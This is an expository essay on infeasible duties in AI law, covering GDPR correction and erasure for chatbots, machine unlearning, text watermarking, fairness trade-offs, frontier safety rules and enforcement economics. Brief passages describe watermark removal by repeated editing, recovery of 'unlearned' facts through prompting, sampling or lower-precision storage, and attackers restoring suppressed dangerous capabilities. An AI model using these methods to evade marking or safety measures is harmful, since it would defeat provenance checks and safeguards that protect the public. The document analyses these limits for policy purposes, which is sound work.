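# Infeasible duties in AI law and their effects on enforcement and compliance

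## When is a legal duty infeasible, and what makes enforcement credible?

Laws on artificial intelligence, and older laws that now apply to it, sometimes impose infeasible duties on developers. A duty is infeasible if those bound by it cannot fully meet it with any reasonable effort while carrying on the regulated activity. Such a duty may go unmet, or it may push companies towards better technology. It may also change how authorities enforce the law and how seriously companies take legal rules in general. Most of the evidence comes from Europe, which has applied data-protection law to computer systems for decades and now also has a dedicated AI statute.

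In April 2024 a public figure complained to the Austrian data-protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for him. He had asked OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot, to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but the filter would then suppress all other information about him too. This is the complainant's account, as reported in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) by noyb, a Vienna non-profit that litigates over privacy. Fortune (2024) identified the complainant as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. Correction is technically difficult because a language model has no separate entry for a person that can be edited. It predicts likely next words, and it produces a wrong date from the same set of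 numbers as everything else. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that the "technology has to follow the legal requirements" regardless.

The legal requirements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main statute on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, Article 16 gives people a right to have errors rectified, and Article 15 lets them see what data a company holds on them and where it came from. EU law has required accuracy since 1995. National data-protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and fines can reach 4% of a company's global annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead (the "one-stop shop"). For OpenAI, that is now Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

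The record that follows also involves two other EU laws. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 led to cookie banners because a 2009 amendment requires websites to get consent before they store or read information on a visitor's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the visitor requested. A directive works through national statutes, so each country picks its own enforcer, which is the data-protection authority in some countries and the telecoms regulator in others. The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices, sets duties for "high-risk" systems (data governance, logging, human oversight, accuracy) and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of it, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the makers of general-purpose models.

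### Five kinds of infeasibility

A legal duty can be infeasible for several different reasons. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes technical feasibility, meaning that engineers have agreed solutions for doing what a rule requires, from institutional feasibility, meaning that government has the capacity to develop and implement the rule. The paper is about American proposals, but the distinction is useful elsewhere too. A finer division gives five kinds of obstacle, which differ mainly in what could remove them.

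Some legal duties are mathematically impossible to meet. A law might require a scoring system to be fair, and a regulator might interpret that as passing several numerical tests at once. Guha and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that certain definitions of fairness cannot all be met at once. For example, suppose a lender's AI system scores two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will default. In both groups, the system catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. In the first group, it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, so the false-alarm rate among the 50 good borrowers is 20%. In the second, it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, so the rate among the 80 good borrowers is 5%. Making the false-alarm rates equal would mean giving up one of the other two equalities. Spending more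 on research would not help as long as the groups default at different rates and the predictions are imperfect.

Other duties are beyond present technology. When Guha and colleagues wrote, experts still disagreed about whether developers could reliably watermark AI-written text, which means marking it so that software can recognise it later. According to OpenAI, permanently correcting a single false statement is also not yet possible. Any claim that a duty is technically infeasible needs a date, and in AI a recent one, because a method developed within the next year may make the claim false.

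Missing institutions are a third obstacle. Guha and colleagues found no US agency well placed or resourced to audit AI systems, and pointed out that outside auditors are useful only if someone can vouch for their independence. Standards may be missing as well. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief on the same research, warned against expecting uniform practice on terms like "dangerous capabilities" without clear guidance. A missing institution makes a duty infeasible only when compliance depends on that institution. A firm cannot obtain a legally required independent audit if no auditor exists, but it can still meet a duty to build a safe product if the agency has no inspectors, although the duty will be hard to enforce.

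A legal duty can also be infeasible because complying would be ruinously expensive. In March 2025 noyb brought a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his sons, alongside true details such as his home town and the number of his children. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), nobody can be sure of having erased such an output without retraining the entire model. Retraining is possible, but doing it for each person who complains would presumably put most developers out of business. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites estimates that ordinary compliance with the AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some types of system, and up to 17% of a system's total expense. Those costs are heavy, and a small firm might not survive them, but they are far lower than the cost of retraining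 a large model on request.

Finally, a duty may be impossible to verify, as Holmen's case also shows. OpenAI has since updated ChatGPT to search the web when someone asks who a person is, and the murder story has stopped appearing, but he cannot check whether it remains somewhere in the system. Marino and Lane describe a similar problem with training data. A developer may need to confirm facts about data that untrusted outsiders supplied, sometimes without seeing it, and researchers class this as an open problem. A firm might fully meet an unverifiable duty without anyone knowing, but the duty becomes infeasible in the sense used here once the law also requires the firm to demonstrate compliance, as the GDPR does.

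### Results, efforts and prohibitions

Whether an obstacle makes a duty infeasible depends on what the duty requires. A duty of result requires an outcome, such as a correct date of birth. A duty of effort requires only reasonable steps towards that outcome, so a firm that takes them has complied even if the date is sometimes wrong. The GDPR's accuracy principle combines the two, since Article 5 requires data to be accurate and also requires "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify errors. Much of the dispute over chatbots is about which part of that provision governs.

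By contrast, anyone can obey a prohibition by not acting. This is the basis of noyb's case. De Graaf argues that a system which cannot produce accurate results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". On that reading, the law requires nothing impossible, because OpenAI can comply immediately by preventing ChatGPT from discussing real people.

But a general-purpose chatbot cannot easily avoid that subject. Blocking one name removes true statements along with false ones, and blocking every name would leave a very different product. A company's choice not to act is therefore mainly a choice not to offer the service, and a duty of accuracy, read as strictly as noyb reads it, comes close to a ban on the service. Perhaps Europe should have such a ban, and Italy's data protection authority did temporarily restrict ChatGPT's data processing in March 2023. But a legislature that wants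 a ban can enact one openly. The definition of infeasibility includes the words "while carrying on the regulated activity" because almost any duty is feasible for a company willing to shut down.

Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. If some are not, the accuracy duty does not apply to them, and the question of whether compliance is feasible does not arise.

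### Fuller on laws that demand the impossible

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller made the classic argument against impossible laws in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Fuller saw law as the enterprise of governing human conduct by rules, and a rule cannot govern conduct if nobody can follow it. He listed eight ways a lawmaker can fail, including secret rules, retroactive rules and rules that require the impossible, and held that if a lawmaker fails totally in any one of them, the result does not deserve to be called a legal system. He also objected on moral grounds, writing that ordering a person to do an impossible act conveys "indifference to his powers of self-determination" (reproduced in the Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”*).

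His most useful point for regulation is a comparison with teaching. A good teacher may ask pupils for more than they can manage and then sincerely praise what they did achieve. An official applying an impossible law must either punish people who were unable to obey, which is unjust, or ignore the violations, which weakens respect for the law.

Fuller accepted strict liability, meaning liability without fault, in civil law but attacked it in criminal law. A company that blasts rock, for example, may have to pay for the damage however careful it was. The law is then putting a surcharge on blasting rather than ordering the company to blast harmlessly. Fuller accepted this as long as the law clearly specifies which activities carry the surcharge.

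Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, thinks Fuller was wrong to say that strict liability demands the impossible. The blaster could nearly always have avoided liability by doing something else, such as buying less dynamite, but had no way to be sure of avoiding it. Gardner also argues, against Fuller's larger claim, that a rule people cannot reliably follow is still law, though defective as law. By that reasoning, one infeasible duty does not stop the GDPR from being law.

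Gardner's distinction between punishment and compensation is useful for judging liability for chatbot errors. In a private lawsuit, sparing a blameless defendant leaves the loss with the victim. When a defendant escapes punishment, no one else directly bears it, so Gardner wants stronger protection for the accused. Making OpenAI compensate Holmen without proof of fault would resemble Fuller's surcharge on blasting. An administrative fine for an error that no one could have prevented is closer to punishment and harder to defend.

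### The deterrence condition

Fuller's argument concerns what law ought to be. The economist's account of compliance, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968, leaves legitimacy out and asks what pays. In its basic form a firm complies when

p × F > c

where p is the probability of a penalty, F is its size and c is the cost of complying. Take a fine of €20 million with a 5% chance of being imposed. The expected penalty is €1 million, so a firm that can comply for €600,000 will do so, and one that would have to spend €2 million will not. The authority can change the second firm's mind by raising either the fine or the odds.

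The formula quietly assumes that spending c buys safety from the penalty. Dropping that assumption gives a more general version:

(p₀ − p₁) × F > c

Here p₀ is the chance of a penalty if the firm does nothing, and p₁ is the chance after it has done its best. With a feasible duty, p₁ is close to zero and the two versions agree. With an infeasible duty of result, the firm is in breach either way. If the authority asks only whether a breach occurred, p₁ equals p₀ and the left-hand side is zero, however large the fine is. The firm that spends €600,000 on better accuracy still expects to lose €1 million in fines.

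A larger fine still affects the firm's choices. It gives the firm a reason to leave the market once the expected penalty exceeds the profit from staying, and a reason to invest in anything that lowers the chance of a penalty without reducing the breach, such as an impressive compliance file or a good litigation team. The incentive to improve returns only if the authority is more lenient toward firms that get closer to the target, so that p₁ falls below p₀. When the duty is infeasible and the authority gives no credit for getting closer to it, the condition therefore fails as a guide to substantive improvement.

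In either version, the probability that matters is the firm's own estimate. Enforcement is credible to the degree that regulated firms expect a breach to be found and to have consequences. Chatbot errors are easy to find, since anyone can type in a name, but the consequences come slowly. The case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and decided in September that the birth-date complaint was not for it alone to handle. By January 2025 the file had reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland, and noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* project page still listed the case as pending after two years and five months. Holmen's complaint also went to Ireland and, according to noyb, was pending a year and eight months after filing. These two cases are not unusual. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that no European data-protection authority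 apart from Italy's has published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, and noyb counts 408 of its own 890 cases as pending. A fine of 4% of global turnover is large, but a firm that watches this record may reasonably put p quite low.

Firms have reasons to obey besides money. They may regard the rule or the regulator as legitimate, their staff may have always worked that way, or they may fear for their reputation. ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer without any ruling from an authority. Embarrassment may have contributed, but a chatbot that searches the web is also a better product, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive mattered. An infeasible duty could plausibly weaken these non-financial motives too, because a rule that nobody can keep is hard to respect, and a company that is always in breach of something may get used to it.

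### Four suspected outcomes and a rival explanation

Critics of infeasible duties expect one or more of four effects. Selective enforcement means acting against only a few of the many violators in the same breach, with the targets determined by the authority's discretion or limited budget. Forbearance is Fuller's official looking away, in which an authority knows of breaches and chooses not to apply the rule, or applies it late or softly. Symbolic compliance, or box-ticking, means producing policies, forms and audits that show compliance without changing the practice the rule is meant to change. Spillover is the most worrying for anyone who cares about AI safety, because critics suspect that firms used to breaching one rule become laxer about others, including rules they could keep and that guard against serious harm.

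All four can also arise where the duty is feasible. Understaffed authorities enforce any law selectively and slowly, and firms that expect no inspection have little reason to do more than the paperwork. The main rival explanation is therefore that the rules fail for lack of enforcement. The two explanations differ on what stricter enforcement would achieve. If weak enforcement is the cause, more inspections and fines should bring real compliance, whereas if infeasibility is the cause, they should lead to more penalties, withdrawals from the market and better paperwork, while the underlying breach stays much the same.

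In the birth-date complaint, Schrems asked OpenAI to correct the date, which it called impossible, and to give him access to his data and its sources. De Graaf argued that keeping records of training data is clearly possible. If she is right, the access request was feasible even if the correction was not. According to noyb, OpenAI satisfied neither request, and both have been pending ever since. This is some evidence, from one case, that weak enforcement explains the noncompliance.

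## Which duties on AI developers cannot be fully met?

### Correcting and erasing false statements about people

Whether OpenAI had to correct the birth date depends on which GDPR provision applies. The accuracy principle in Article 5 leaves some room for reasonable efforts that fall short, but the right to rectification in Article 16 has no such wording. People can insist that wrong data about them be corrected without undue delay, and Article 17 grants erasure in similarly plain terms wherever one of its grounds applies. The drafters did include an exception for impossibility in Article 19, which obliges a company to pass a correction on to everyone who received the data "unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort".

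European authorities have read the GDPR strictly. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate their work, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. The taskforce's May 2024 report stated that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to justify non-compliance, since the GDPR requires companies to design for data protection from the start. The taskforce found that OpenAI's transparency measures help users avoid misreading ChatGPT's output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024). It also noted that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when rectification is not feasible, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

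The statement on impossibility rules out an excuse, but it does not settle what OpenAI would have to do to comply or whether the wrong data are in the model. The taskforce had also yet to examine OpenAI's own proposals for some of the problems it raised. noyb argues that the GDPR covers data inside a system as much as data shown to users, so filtering a false statement out of the answers is not enough. But Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data and that people's rights apply to the chatbot's inputs and outputs. On Hamburg's view, a good filter might satisfy most of the duty, whereas on noyb's the developer has to change the model itself.

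Researchers have worked for years on machine unlearning, which means modifying a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to August 2026, defines exact unlearning by comparison with a second model trained from scratch on everything except those data. Because training involves chance, the modified model must follow the same probability distribution as the retrained one. Giving the right answers to a list of test questions is not enough. No developer could afford to retrain a model for every deletion request, so the practical question is how well approximate methods work.

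Those unlearning methods do not yet work well enough. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven of them on models with up to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They checked whether each method removed the chosen facts, preserved everything else, kept the model's answers from revealing which data were gone, and let the provider show evidence of the removal. No method passed all four tests on TOFU, one of the two benchmarks, which consists of facts about invented authors. Seven removed the facts thoroughly, but ten did too much damage to what the model should have kept. The one that did not, DPO, gave outsiders clues about what it had removed. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning.

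Tiwary and colleagues also propose a remedy, and its design matters for the legal question. Their audit compares how probable an answer is under the original model and under the modified one:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [ln p(original) − ln p(modified)]

A large G means that the answer has become much less probable. A G of 6 means that each token (a word or part of a word) is about 400 times less probable on average. Where a method leaves too little difference for the audit to detect, the remedy is to train the model further, pushing G towards 6 for the unwanted data and keeping it near zero for the rest. When someone uses the system, the original model drafts the reply, and a filter rejects any draft with a high G and requests another. The resulting scores for leakage and auditing matched those of a fully retrained model, and the score for forgetting came close. Preservation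 of other knowledge improved for nine of the eleven methods but remained worse than in the retrained model.

This is an advance, but the original model still runs inside the product and still contains the person's data. On noyb's reading, the company has hidden the data without erasing any of it. The audit is also limited as evidence because the provider computes the score and may have trained the model to do well on it, so a complainant would still have to take the provider's word.

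Later tests have often contradicted apparent successes in making models forget. Xu and colleagues describe studies that recovered supposedly forgotten material by using particular prompts, sampling repeatedly, or storing the model's parameters at lower precision, though they caution that such probes can also produce false positives. A fact may also remain outside the model, in a search index, a cache or a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Real requests are harder to meet than the benchmark, because a developer may not know which training documents a statement came from.

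Probably no training document contained the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. At best, unlearning produces a model that was never trained on a person's data, and such a model can still make up claims about that person. Even retraining, which noyb suggested was the only way to rule out a repeat of the murder story, may therefore not prevent one. Rectification instead requires what researchers call knowledge editing, which replaces a wrong association in the model with the right one. A developer can attempt this for a known error such as a wrong birth date, but nobody can do it in advance for every false statement a model might produce about eight billion people.

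The obstacle depends on the right in question. Present technology cannot guarantee that a general-purpose chatbot will never again state a falsehood about a given person. For full erasure, the affordable substitutes for retraining are incomplete and hard to verify. Developers can already take reasonable steps, such as connecting the chatbot to web search and training it to admit when it lacks information, which noyb complained ChatGPT had failed to do with the birth date. Article 5 is therefore feasible if "every reasonable step" governs, but Article 16 is infeasible if it is read literally and applied to every possible model output.

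### Marking AI-written text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act addresses a similar difficulty by writing technical limits into the duty. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December 2026.

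An image file can carry a signed label in its metadata, but text loses any such label when someone copies and pastes it, so the main option for text is a statistical watermark in the choice of words. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, analyse a simple version modelled on SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini models. A secret key and the four preceding tokens together assign a pseudorandom 0 or 1 to each candidate for the next token, and the sampling procedure favours candidates with a 1. A detector that holds the key recomputes these values and checks whether the share of 1s is higher than the roughly one half expected in ordinary text. Google evaluated about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in quality on the feedback measures it reported.

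The watermark works only where the wording can vary. Its average strength at each token is (1 − C)/4, where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the candidate tokens. If two tokens are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the share of 1s rises from 50% to 62.5%. If only one token is possible, as in the middle of a fixed quotation, C is 1 and there is no signal. Factual answers and standard phrases therefore carry a weaker watermark than a short story does.

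Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that strong watermarking, meaning a mark that no efficient attacker can remove without spoiling the text, is impossible under fairly general assumptions. The attacker needs a way to make small random changes and a way to judge whether the text is still a good answer to the prompt. The attacker repeatedly changes the text, keeping only the changes that preserve its quality. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random pick from the possible good answers. A detector that flagged most good answers would constantly implicate innocent writers, so a usable detector will probably miss the altered text. The theorem rules out a guarantee against all attackers, but Delbianco and colleagues stress that it does not make deployed watermarks useless. Many people who pass on AI text never try to remove the mark.

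A theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues limits detection even when nobody is attacking. Let V be the total variation distance between human and machine text, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. It runs from 0, when the sources are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. For any detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + V − V²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. No detector can have an AUROC above 0.68 when V is 0.2, or above 0.995 when V is 0.9. As models come to write more like people, V shrinks and detectors of unmarked text get worse, whoever builds them. A watermark deliberately makes machine text differ more from human text, but editing reduces that difference.

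How much text does a watermark detector need, then? The detector that Delbianco and colleagues analyse averages the 0s and 1s over n tokens and flags the text when this mean score exceeds

1/2 + √(ln(1/a) / (2n))

where a is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. Unmarked text should average 1/2, and the extra margin allows for luck, which matters less in longer texts. The expected score of marked text is

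1/2 + e(1 − d)^(h+1)

Here e is the watermark's strength, d is the share of tokens an editor has replaced at random, and h is the number of preceding tokens that each token's value depends on. The exponent is h + 1 because the detector loses a token's value if the editor changes that token or any of the h tokens before it.

Suppose that e = 0.1, a = 0.01 and h = 4. For unedited text, the expected score reaches the threshold when n = ln(100)/(2 × 0.1²), or about 230 tokens. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens, the signal shrinks from 0.1 to 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.059, and the required length rises to about 660 tokens. Even at those lengths, detection succeeds only about half the time, because the score is roughly as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. By the paper's formula, ensuring that at least 95% of marked texts are caught takes about 750 tokens without editing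 and about 2,150 with it. Those figures are conservative, and a tighter approximation from the same paper, with a less cautious threshold, lowers them to about 390 and 1,130.

Signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice on marking, which the Commission published in June 2026, must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, but need not mark shorter text (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). Most other content needs at least two layers of marking, but text needs only one. Watermarks can be hard to confirm in edited text near the 200-token cut-off. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues that replaced a tenth of the tokens, the detector confirmed the watermark in only 24% of marked texts at 200 tokens and returned an inconclusive result for about two thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed 90%.

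The simulation makes detection look easier than it is, since it covers only random word replacement, not paraphrase or translation. The researchers calibrated a detector on clean output and then gave it texts with 15% of the tokens replaced. The share of marked texts that it wrongly classed as unmarked rose from about 10% to between 80% and nearly 100%. A provider could therefore mislead readers by truthfully publishing the lower figure while its detector failed on most of the text that people actually circulate.

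Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that applies the best available watermark meets its duty even if a determined attacker can remove it. The Guidelines define robustness to cover adversarial attacks as well as common alterations, which without a qualifier would come close to requiring what Zhang and colleagues proved impossible. But the Guidelines also state that a provider need not use a solution that is "not yet developed or available on the market". Feasibility is an objective test, so a small company cannot plead its own lack of engineers, although the general cost of implementation does count. The Guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

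The duty to mark text is feasible, but nobody has said what share of marked text a detector must catch. According to the law firm PLMJ, the Code has no numerical measure of effectiveness. The Code also lets providers restrict text-watermark detectors to specialists while the results are unreliable, whereas the Guidelines oblige providers to make detection available to the people who may encounter the content. A provider could therefore follow the Code closely and still leave an ordinary reader with no way to check a suspicious message.

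### Fairness measures that conflict

In the lending example, the catch rate and the reliability of the flags were 80% in both groups, but the false-alarm rates were 20% and 5%. An identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 explains why:

false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

In this formula, p is the share of the group who default, v is the share of flagged people who default, and t is the share of defaulters the system catches. In a group of N people, the system catches tpN defaulters. If a share v of the people it flags are defaulters, it must also flag tpN(1 − v)/v good borrowers by mistake. Dividing this by the number of good borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives the false-alarm rate. If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the system makes no false alarms or catches no defaulters.

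The lender can choose which equality to give up. It could raise the false-alarm rate in the second group to 20% and still catch 80% of the defaulters there. It would then flag 16 good borrowers along with 16 defaulters, so only half the flags in that group would be correct, and those good borrowers would bear the harm. Or it could hold false alarms at 5% and keep 80% of its flags correct in both groups, but it would then catch only 10 of the 50 defaulters in the first group and bear the losses from the rest.

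A law that required all three equalities would be impossible to obey, but current laws generally don't go that far. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them, but it doesn't name a statistical test. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit that compares selection rates between groups, but it sets no pass mark. Companies can meet both requirements. However, it is mathematically unavoidable that they give up at least one measure of equality, and a regulator or court may later prefer that one. A regulator can remove this risk by saying which measure counts, though that choice is more political than technical.

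### Safety duties read as guarantees

A safety duty would be infeasible if it required a developer to ensure that nobody ever misuses a model. Testing cannot establish that. Suppose testers make 10,000 independent attempts to extract dangerous help and every one fails. The true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a million similar attempts on the released model would produce about 300 successes. The real risk is higher because attackers study the defences and adapt.

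Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does not guarantee safety either. Xu and colleagues report that a method called RMU lowers a model's accuracy on a benchmark of hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions while largely preserving its general ability. But the benchmark measures answers to questions, not the ability to carry out an attack, and RMU was among the methods that failed two of the four tests run by Tiwary and colleagues. For dangerous skills, Xu and colleagues say the typical failure is that an attacker can recover a capability the developer has suppressed. A mathematical proof of safety would avoid the limits of testing, but it would need a precise definition of harm across every conversation a model might have, and it would hold only under its assumptions.

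California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires no such guarantee. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not merely because someone misused its model.

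The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and mitigate systemic risks. A voluntary code, separate from the one on marking, explains in detail how to do this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and explain why they consider a given level acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as tests that understate a model's abilities. They must also give independent evaluators access to their models, keep records for ten years and report some serious incidents within two days.

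The commitment to release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable comes closest to a duty of result. If the risks are not acceptable, the company has to restrict the model, withdraw it or add protections. But the company writes and applies the criteria, so it can comply without proving that nothing will go wrong. The EU's AI Office may still dispute a company's idea of acceptable risk, which makes the duty unclear in borderline cases. Companies can also meet the duty to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, because the code accepts qualitative estimates and requires only that signatories use the best available methods. A rule that required accurate estimates would be infeasible, since nobody can make such estimates with much confidence.

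These safety duties require a lot of staff and money, but a well-funded developer can meet them. Anyone who argues that infeasible rules are discrediting frontier safety law therefore needs to show that the damage comes from other laws, most obviously the GDPR. Of the duties that developers cannot fully meet, only those on correction and erasure are arguably already in force.

| Duty | Does current law demand it? | Status in December 2026 |
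|---|---|---|
| Ensure that a chatbot never repeats or invents a falsehood about a given person | Yes, if Article 16 of the GDPR applies literally to model output | Infeasible: beyond present technology |
| Erase a person's data from a model completely, on each request | Yes, if the model itself contains personal data | Infeasible: retraining is ruinously expensive, and no cheaper method passed every test by Tiwary and colleagues |
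| Watermark text so that no attacker can remove the mark | No, because Article 50(2) has a feasibility qualifier | Infeasible: mathematically impossible under general assumptions |
| Equalise all three error measures across groups with different default rates | No, unless a regulator or court insists on all of them | Infeasible: mathematically impossible for imperfect predictions |
| Guarantee that nobody misuses a model, or prove it safe | No | Infeasible: beyond present technology and impossible to verify by testing |
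| Meet the AI Act's ordinary requirements | Yes | Costly: up to 17% of a system's total expense, in an estimate cited by Marino and Lane |
| Write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework | Yes in California; in the EU, the code is one way to meet the Act's duties | Costly but feasible, with some doubt about what counts as acceptable risk |
| Take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate | Yes, under Article 5 of the GDPR | Unclear: the taskforce found OpenAI's measures insufficient without settling what would be enough |
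| Mark AI-written text and make it detectable | Yes, as far as technically feasible | Unclear: feasible, but with no required detection rate |
| Take appropriate measures against bias | Yes, for high-risk systems | Unclear: the Act names no statistical measure |

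## What do authorities do when nearly everyone is in breach?

An authority that finds a whole industry in breach cannot bring a case against every firm. How it uses the few cases it can bring also affects duties that firms can meet. An invented example shows why.

### A regulator with five cases a year

Suppose an authority supervises 100 firms and has staff for five cases a year. The law requires every firm to run security tests, which cost €2 million a year, and sets a fine of €20 million for skipping them. If k firms skip the tests and the authority picks its cases among them at random, each violator expects to lose

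20 × 5/k million euros a year.

Testing is worth the money while at most 50 firms are in breach. At 50, the expected fine equals the cost of testing. With 40 firms in breach, each expects to lose €2.5 million, so some of them start testing. That raises the odds of being fined for the rest, and more firms start testing until hardly any are in breach. With 60 firms in breach, the expected fine is only about €1.7 million. Some firms that had been testing stop, which lowers the odds of being fined further, and eventually all 100 are in breach, each expecting to lose €1 million. The same fine and staff can therefore produce nearly full compliance or almost none, depending on how many firms were in breach at the start.

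If the law also imposes a duty that nobody can meet, such as never letting a chatbot say anything false about a person, all 100 firms breach it. If the authority uses three of its five cases on this accuracy duty, only two remain for security tests. The expected fine for skipping the tests then falls to 20 × 2/k, and the limit drops from 50 firms to 20.

| Firms skipping the tests | Expected fine with five cases | Expected fine with two cases |
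|---|---|---|
| 10 | €10 million | €4 million |
| 20 | €5 million | €2 million |
| 40 | €2.5 million | €1 million |
| 50 | €2 million | €0.8 million |
| 100 | €1 million | €0.4 million |

An industry with 40 violators would have returned to general compliance with five enforcement cases, but with only two, most of its firms end up in breach. The accuracy cases also cost each firm an average of €600,000 a year, and no firm can reduce that cost by complying.

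If the authority openly shelves the accuracy duty, all five cases go back to security tests and the limit returns to 50. Openness matters because a firm that only sees breaches go unpunished may conclude that the authority has stopped enforcing the security duty too. Shelving can also come too late. Once all 100 firms have stopped testing, the expected fine with five cases a year is only €1 million, and the authority would need more than ten cases a year to make testing worthwhile again.

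Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, described this trap in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). He proposed concentrating enforcement and announcing in advance the order in which targets will be pursued. In the example, the authority could declare that all five cases will go to a named group of 40 firms. If they all stay in breach, each expects to lose €2.5 million, so they comply. The authority then needs almost no cases to maintain the threat and can extend it to another group. This works only for a duty that firms can meet. If the duty is infeasible, the first group cannot comply, and the authority has to keep using its cases on them.

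The economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer found a different reason for leniency in *Too Many to Fail* (2007), a model of bank failures. When one bank fails, the regulator can let it close because healthy banks can buy its assets. When many fail together, there are too few buyers and a bailout becomes cheaper. Banks that foresee this have a reason to make the same investments as their rivals, so that if they fail, they fail together. AI developers may likewise be safer in a breach that their rivals share, because a ban on one inaccurate chatbot leaves the public plenty of others, while a ban on all of them would be far more disruptive. The comparison is weaker for fines, which an authority can impose on a whole industry without shutting it down.

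Authorities tend to pursue large companies rather than choose cases at random, and one good precedent may change the behaviour of firms that never face a case. But their capacity is limited. Ireland's Data Protection Commission finished four large inquiries in 2025 and received 16,160 new cases, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Many of the new cases were presumably minor, so the ratio of inquiries to new cases is not the probability of a fine.

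### Picking cases: generative AI under the GDPR

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply and every national authority could act for its own residents. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in the spring of 2023. The Polish case began when a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented biographical details about him.

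Italy's authority, the Garante, went further. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned the processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended access in Italy (PPC Land, 2026). The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered a list of changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced an age check.

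In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that the company had not reported the March 2023 leak, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training began, had an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. OpenAI could have met most of these duties without new technology. A company can at least choose a legal basis and document it before training, even though lawyers dispute which one fits data from the open web. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) also lists accuracy among the Garante's findings, but the later judgment does not include it among the breaches behind the fine.

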